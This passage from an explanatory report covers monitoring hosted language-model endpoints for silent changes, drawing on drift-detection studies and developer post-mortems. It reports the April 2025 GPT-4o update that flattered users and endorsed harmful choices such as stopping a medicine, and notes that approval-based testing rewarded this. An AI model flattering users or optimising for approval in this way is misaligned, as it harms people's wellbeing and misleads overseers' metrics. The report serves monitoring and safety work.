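### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues then sampled 189 live endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. An endpoint is one provider's service for one model. Each hour they compared the latest 24 samples, roughly one day's worth, with the 24 before them. They flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

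They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven providers. That is 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, but the rate varied a lot between providers. Fireworks had nine changes on 14 endpoints. OpenAI had none on 19, although about six would be expected at the average rate. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and which customers might expect to stay the same.

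With such a strict rule, random noise is unlikely to explain many of these results. But nobody outside the companies knows what changed. In June and July 2025, the researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, and none confirmed a specific change. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

At least one of the 37 was probably harmless. On an endpoint run by Chutes, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change to the software that splits text into tokens.

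The rule for live endpoints is also much less sensitive than the controlled test. An S of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7 on average, and a slight update could easily fall short of that. Because the rule compares neighbouring days, it could also miss drift that builds over several weeks.

The method has practical limits too. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, returned log probabilities. A provider could also recognise the letter "x" and return a stored answer, though it would risk embarrassment if caught.

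### Requests with two tied answers

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, need only the token itself. They look for requests on which the model's two likeliest first tokens are almost exactly tied, and they set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, as low as it will go. If token A's raw score is higher than token B's by d, and the temperature is T, then A's share of the choices between the two is

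share of A = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

Suppose an update moves d from 0 to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, A's share rises from 50% to 50.25%, and an outsider would need about 160,000 answers for the difference to reach two standard errors. At a temperature of 0.001, the same update raises A's share to 99.995%, and a few answers are enough.

Exact ties should be extremely rare, but computers round numbers, and fluctuations between batches can resolve a near-tie either way. The researchers looked for prompts that produce these near-ties by sending very short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that got more than one answer. They found at least one on 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched.

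In a larger version of the earlier controlled test, with nine models, five tied requests sent three times each gave an AUC of 0.9. Hourly checks with this method would cost about $2.20 a year. Among the older methods that read only text, the closest had an AUC of 0.88 and would cost $67 a year.

Chauvin and colleagues also checked 53 live endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change if the answers stayed close to the reference for at least four days and then far from it for at least four more, so the rule can't give a prompt warning. Eight endpoints met this rule. One did so because Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512 on 29 January 2026, according to its public changelog. Customers who kept using the old name got replies from a different model.

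Eight changes in 23 days is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the first study. But eight is a small number, and the researchers had chosen mainly cheap endpoints, so this is poor evidence that changes became more common.

### Comparison with a trusted copy

Comparing a service with its own past won't reveal that the provider substituted a cheaper model before the first check. An outsider can instead compare the service with a copy of the model from a source they trust, such as its developer. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) cites a study by Gao and others in which 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the original weights.

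Bruckner's own method is to request things like a random number between 1 and 100. Models are bad at answering randomly, and the answers they overuse differ from model to model. With about 120 one-word answers, the method wrongly rejected about 11% of genuine models and wrongly accepted about 11% of impostors. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use similar questions to check resellers. Their check takes 250 requests and costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents on the four models they priced. They found that changing settings could make some services fail the check even with the right model.

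A correct alarm can still be of little interest. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) run a monitoring service, described in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, that sends 800 short requests every few hours and compares the answers with earlier ones. When the service raised an alarm about the provider Parasail in December 2025, Parasail confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. Such a move doesn't necessarily make replies worse. At another provider, DeepInfra, nearly every check of one model in November 2025 set off an alarm, so a customer would have learned almost nothing from another one.

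### What providers disclose

Outsiders would need these tests less if providers announced their changes. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined the public documents and terms of service of nine model providers. All nine offer versioned model names, but none publishes enough for an outsider to verify that the model answering a request is the one described in the provider's safety tests. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in 19 months.

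Six of the nine also have terms that restrict benchmarking, or restrict competing uses broadly enough to discourage it. Customers should therefore read the contract before sending hourly test requests. One person did all the scoring, although a co-author audited the evidence, and a lawyer might read some clauses more narrowly.

Abraham and Bucknall count an undisclosed change to a safety classifier as a silent update, even if the chatbot's weights stay the same. An operator who rents a streaming classifier could therefore see its flag rate jump because the provider had replaced the classifier.

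### An outside test alongside the classifier's record

The hardware chain should expect an occasional unannounced change, and these tests can detect many of them for a few dollars a year. But an alarm from one of the tests doesn't show whether the chatbot's advice about bleach got worse. The streaming classifier's scores are relevant to that advice, but they can miss every other kind of change. Richter and colleagues' test is in between, since it sends fixed prompts but scores the replies for a single behaviour. Using the test results and the classifier's scores together narrows down the possible explanations for a change.

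| Outside test | Flag rate | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Changes | The model changed, and its advice or its style of writing changed too |
| Alarm | Steady | The model changed harmlessly, or in a way the classifier misses |
| No alarm | Changes | Traffic shift, or classifier degradation caused by new subjects |
| No alarm | Steady | Probably no large change |

These are only likely explanations. For example, if the chain sends its test requests straight to the rented model, it won't detect a mistake in its own system prompt. It could include the system prompt in those requests, at a slightly higher cost per request.

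The combination helps most when an alarm comes while the flag rate is steady, as it was in the hidden-drift example. If a new version of the model caused that drift, an outside test could well detect it, because the test doesn't depend on the classifier. The chain would then know when to have staff read unflagged replies. Reading 10,000 of them, as in that example, is a lot to do continuously but reasonable once or twice a year.

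The outside alarm also gives the operator an approximate date for the change. A CUSUM chart needs strong evidence because it tests for a change at every moment. With a date, the operator can compare the flag rates before and after it just once, using the same hours of the week. In the earlier example, where the flag rate rises from 0.59% to 0.68%, CUSUM needed about 210,000 replies to detect the rise. A single comparison at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting it with about 48,000. If outside alarms come about once a year, the comparison should raise a false alarm about a harmless change only about once in 20 years.

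This would save little time in the example, because CUSUM takes only 21 hours and the outside alarm might come a day late. It matters more for smaller changes, where a three-week wait would shrink to about five days.

None of these researchers tested the combination, and there is little official guidance on it. For the NIST report AI 800-4, Rao and colleagues held three workshops with more than 250 participants in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. They call best practices and validated methods for monitoring deployed systems "nascent" and report a lack of trusted guidelines or standards. They list detecting drift as a barrier, and setting baselines and alarm thresholds as a gap. They leave open how often to monitor, how to enable continuing third-party tests, and how to balance automated and human checks.

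The report records these problems without recommending a method. Its literature search ended in June 2025, before either paper by Chauvin and colleagues came out, so it doesn't assess the cheap tests. Participants also named cost as a barrier to monitoring. The newer tests have nearly removed that barrier to detecting whether a model has changed, but not to detecting whether its replies have become more dangerous.

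## Reports of real regressions and how they were noticed

Developers are better placed than outsiders to find out why a model changed and whether its replies got worse. They have published post-mortems of several serious regressions, explaining what went wrong and how they found out. These regressions happened in ordinary use and were not planted to test a detector.

### An update that made ChatGPT too agreeable

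In April 2025 OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. One person wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported a decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's news report *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

OpenAI published two explanations of GPT‑4o's sycophancy (excessive agreement with users). *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes this to putting too much weight on short-term user feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, dated 2 May 2025, gives a much fuller explanation.

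The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added a training reward for the kind of replies users mark with a thumbs-up. Users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

Before its release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard test sets, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and conversation. The safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some experienced staff who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI relied on the good test results and released the update, and it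 left the testers' doubts out of its first account of what happened.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early usage and what it calls internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. That night it edited the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the old version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI doesn't say which signal came first.

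It then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when the metrics look good, to consider a trial phase for volunteers, and to announce even subtle updates.

The A/B test is the most interesting failure for anyone designing a drift detector. Such a test largely rules out traffic shift because it compares two versions over the same period, but this one measured approval, which the update had trained the model to win. A chart of thumbs-up ratings would probably have shown the regression as an improvement. A business that trained its chatbot to lower a classifier's scores would similarly spoil that classifier as a monitor.

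### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

Anthropic's 2025 post-mortem describes three faults that overlapped in August and September. The easiest one to recognise produced stray Thai and Chinese characters.

On 5 August, Anthropic's system began misrouting some Claude Sonnet 4 requests, at first 0.8% of them, to servers set up for an upcoming version with a million-token context window. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got consistently poor service while others noticed nothing. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

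The remaining fault was in how Anthropic's software chose tokens. On one type of chip, it used a fast approximate search to find the most likely next tokens. On 25 or 26 August (the post-mortem gives both dates), engineers released a rewrite of the token-selection code and removed a workaround from December 2024 because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug that sometimes made the search return completely wrong results. The bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and its behaviour could change when engineers turned on debugging tools.

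Anthropic normally relies on benchmarks, safety tests, performance measurements, manual checks and an initial release to a small group, but none of these caught the faults in time. One reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark that grades final answers may show little change. The company also admits it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their complaints from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's routing change. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read.

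Anthropic removed the cause of the stray characters on 2 September. It released a routing fix on 4 September, but the fix took until the 16th to reach all of its own platform. It reversed the token-selection change for one model on 4 September and for another on the 12th. On its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic announced on 12 September that it had found the causes, and it marked the incident resolved on the 17th, six weeks after the routing fault began.

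The company has since added a check for unexpected characters to its release process and developed more sensitive evaluations. It also said it would run quality tests continuously on the live systems, similar to the fixed set of weekly test questions suggested for the hardware chain.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Complaints about Claude returned in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces them to three changes in the company's products.

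The earliest regression began on 4 March, when Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before answering, because long thinking sometimes made the program look frozen. Based on its own tests, the company expected slightly lower intelligence but much faster answers on most tasks. Customers preferred the higher intelligence, and the company restored the old default on 7 April.

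On 26 March Anthropic introduced a bug while trying to cut computing costs. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the program was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, but it did so at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions, and it became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It fixed the bug on 10 April.

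The instruction to be less verbose followed on 16 April. It limited final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between tool calls to 25 words. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and seen no decline. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, and one test showed a 3% drop. They withdrew the instruction in the 20 April release.

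Users were again the first to report the problem, and Anthropic's tests and staff couldn't reproduce it at first. The company has since promised to run a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, to have more staff use the public version, and to gradually release any change that might make the model less capable.

All three changes were in products built on top of the model and did not affect the API. An hourly outside test of the API would have found nothing wrong, even though Claude Code customers' complaints were justified.

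Claude Code caches some of its earlier computation so that the next request costs less, and the reasoning bug kept making the cached work useless. Anthropic believes this is why some customers hit their usage limits sooner than expected. A drift chart of cache failures might therefore have raised an alarm before anyone could explain the forgetfulness, even though cache failures don't measure quality. Anthropic doesn't report whether it kept such a chart.

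### A decline that the developer measured itself

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model in ChatGPT's free version, to make its replies shorter and less flattering. Infobae reports, citing a safety document OpenAI published the same day, that the updated model made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of the company's measures, though fewer than the August model.

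The new version's score on HealthBench, a set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and its score on a harder subset fell from 27.2 to 22.8. On OpenAI's test of mental health conversations, it fell from 51.73 to 48.68, with a standard error of about 0.97 for the new version. If the old score was equally uncertain, this last fall is about 2.2 times the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely, but possible, that it was due to chance.

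In this case the tests detected the decline, and OpenAI released the update anyway. That may be reasonable if users value shorter, less flattering replies enough. OpenAI would have learned nothing new from a drift alarm, but one could have been useful to a business that hadn't read the document.

Status pages are a poorer source of cases. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), an incident notice from 27 October, gave no cause while the company was investigating. "Degraded performance" on a status page can also mean slow or failed requests rather than worse replies.

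### Would a harm classifier have noticed?

None of these accounts includes a classifier's flag rates from before and after the change, so the last column of the table is inferred from the developers' descriptions.

| Change | Effect on replies | Likely effect on a harm classifier's flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Flattery and support for bad decisions | Possibly a rise, from the most dangerous decisions |
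| Misrouted requests | Lower quality for some users | Probably too small to see |
| Stray characters | Thai or Chinese text in English replies | Unclear, since unfamiliar text could raise or lower scores |
| Faulty token selection | Badly chosen tokens | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Lower effort and lost reasoning | Worse or repetitive work | Little or none |
| Instruction to be brief | Shorter replies and worse code | Possibly a fall |
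| GPT-6 Luna update | Shorter replies and more factual errors | Possibly a fall |

Of these regressions, the GPT-4o update is the most likely to have changed a classifier's flag rate. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the sycophantic replies as endorsing harmful content, and some classifiers are trained to recognise dangerous medical advice or encouragement of self-harm. But a classifier would often need the request as well as the reply, since "I'm proud of you for trusting yourself" is harmless unless it answers a user who has just stopped taking an essential medicine.

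About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If each received only one reply a week, that is about 3 million replies an hour, enough to detect a rise in the flag rate from 0.59% to 0.68% in about four minutes. The same rise takes the hardware chain 21 hours to detect. A rise in a much rarer harm could still have gone undetected. With a false-positive rate of 0.5%, detecting a rise from 1 to 2 dangerous replies in 100,000 takes about 1.4 billion replies, or nearly three weeks at 3 million an hour, and OpenAI withdrew the update after five days. Whether a classifier would have caught the regression therefore depends on how often the model endorsed something the classifier would count as dangerous, which OpenAI hasn't published.

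The routing fault shows how an average can hide a problem that affects a small group. Suppose the wrong servers doubled the chance of a flag, from 0.5% to 1%. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall flag rate would rise only from 0.5% to 0.504%. A CUSUM chart set for that rise, with the usual threshold of 13.8, would need about 86 million replies to detect it, or about a year of the hardware chain's traffic. With 16% of requests affected, the overall rate would rise to 0.58%, and a chart set for that rise would need about 226,000 replies.

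An operator can avoid most of this dilution by keeping a separate chart for each group of servers. A chart of only the misrouted requests would need about 7,100 of them. At 0.8% of traffic, that many would arrive among about 890,000 replies, roughly a hundredth of the number the overall chart needs. However, the operator has to know which server produced each reply, and a business that rents its model usually doesn't know this.

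A harm classifier is the wrong tool for detecting the stray characters. A few lines of code can instead count the English replies that contain unrequested Thai letters. Suppose a fault raises the rate of such replies from one in a million to one in 10,000. A CUSUM chart of that count would need about 38,000 replies to detect the fault, or less than four hours at the hardware chain, because each such reply is very strong evidence of a fault. Similar counts of reply length, repeated passages or cache failures take little compute. But someone has to think of each count in advance, and a change in length doesn't indicate a fault when the update was meant to shorten replies.

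### Complaints as a drift detector

User complaints can reveal any kind of failure, including one that no engineer thought to measure, which gives them an advantage over a classifier. But users' standards also change, so complaints can rise even when the model has not got worse.

An article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?*, describes a study by Zihan Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng of how users' ratings of unchanged models shift over time. They used more than 1.2 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people question two anonymous models and vote for the better answer or mark both as bad. For the same pairs of models, the share of "both bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. Returning users became harsher, and newcomers were 11.6 points more critical on their first vote than newcomers a year earlier.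 The pattern held across languages and levels of difficulty.

The researchers attribute this to rising expectations as better models appear. The votes come from people whose purpose is to compare models, so customers of a hardware chain might grow stricter more slowly. Still, an operator who fed complaints into a CUSUM chart with a fixed baseline should expect a false alarm eventually. *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?* advises checking complaints against a fixed reference, and an unchanging set of test questions would serve that purpose.

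A sudden jump in complaints is better evidence of a regression than a slow rise, because users' expectations are unlikely to change overnight. Complaints about Claude jumped on the day of the routing change, and someone comparing a chart of complaints with a list of recent changes might have suspected the connection.

### Failures that return no error

Post-mortems cover a handful of memorable failures, but two studies of Microsoft's internal records also include incidents the company never described in public.

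*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers incidents from June 2020 to February 2024. Engineers and customers, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services. The monitors' false-alarm rate was also higher for the generative AI services, at 11.0% against 3.8%. The AI services' immaturity may explain part of the gap, since nearly half were still in development or preview.

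Many of the monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. One example in the study raises an alarm if more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour, but a call that returns bad advice about bleach doesn't count as a failure. Among the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues classified by symptom, 14.5% involved invalid output from a model, and users often had to report these.

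*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) studied 156 serious incidents at Microsoft from April to June 2025, about 74% of which automated monitoring had detected. Most of these incidents were not behavioural drift. The paper's published counts attach an error code to at least 155 of them, and in 115 it was the general code for a server failure. A monitor can easily count error codes, but a reply with a stray Thai word in the middle is normally marked as a success. The 74% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often a monitor would detect behavioural drift.

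*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) studies failures in which every measurement looks normal. It sorts 36 public incidents into six classes and calls an incident silent if no alert went off and people found it through an audit, a manual review or a complaint.

| Class | What fails | Public incidents | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model drift | The model's behaviour, without an update the operator can see | 4 | 2 |
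| Infrastructure | The servers and software that run the model | 4 | 0 |
| Integration | The connection between the model and its prompts, tools or documents | 10 | 4 |
| Evaluation | The tests and monitors themselves | 5 | 5 |
| Safety and compliance | Replies that break a law or a policy | 13 | 8 |
| Operational | Procedures, alerts and responsibilities | 0 | None to count |

Of the 36 incidents, 19 (53%) were silent, but that figure is less reliable than it looks. Evaluation failures are silent by definition, and without them the share is 14 of 31, or 45%. A second person checked the class of 20 incidents but apparently not whether they were silent, so Bajaj alone made that judgement. The abstract describes operational failures as 100% silent, but the paper's table rates them as delayed and has no real examples of them. Some of the incidents don't involve language models, such as the British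 Post Office's faulty accounting system. Many of the detection times are exactly 7, 14 or 30 days and are probably estimates.

The classes are more useful than the percentage, but they don't reliably predict which failures will be silent. Bajaj considers ordinary error-rate monitoring sufficient for infrastructure failures, and none of the four examples was silent. But Anthropic's three 2025 faults all arose in its infrastructure, and the company found them because users kept complaining.

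The paper distinguishes failures that no available signal could reveal from failures that a known monitor would have caught if anyone had installed it. Most of the regressions in the post-mortems seem to have been of the second kind. A count of unusual characters would have caught the stray Thai, and a test for sycophancy would probably have caught the GPT-4o update. OpenAI was already researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work hadn't become part of the release process.

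### Regressions that never become public cases

Published cases are a very unusual sample of all regressions. A developer has little reason to publish a post-mortem on a fault that a monitor caught within an hour, and can't publish one on a fault that nobody noticed. Anthropic says it doesn't usually share so much technical detail, and that it did so in 2025 because of the scope and complexity of the faults.

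Published post-mortems can give a misleading picture of how regressions are noticed. Suppose a hundred updates make a company's models worse. Automated monitors catch 80 of them within an hour, users notice another 15, and nobody notices the last five. If the company publishes post-mortems on only five of the regressions that users noticed, users will have given the first warning in every published case, even though monitors caught 80% of the regressions. A company with no monitors could publish the same five post-mortems.

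None of the developers in these cases credits a streaming classifier with the first warning. Given how the cases were selected, this is only weak evidence that classifiers are bad at giving the first warning. The cases are stronger evidence that serious regressions can pass ordinary release tests, since one example is enough to prove it.

Selection also affects which kinds of behaviour appear in the record. If an update made a chatbot recommend mixing bleach with acid, a harm classifier would have a good chance of catching it early, and the public might never hear of it. This may be partly why the post-mortems are full of flattery, forgetfulness and stray characters, which existing safeguards weren't designed to detect. The record is therefore not good evidence that updates rarely make replies more dangerous.

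Internal records like Microsoft's remove part of the bias because they include incidents that monitors caught, but they still omit the ones nobody noticed. An operator can estimate how common those are only by deliberately making harmful changes to a copy of the service that no customer uses.
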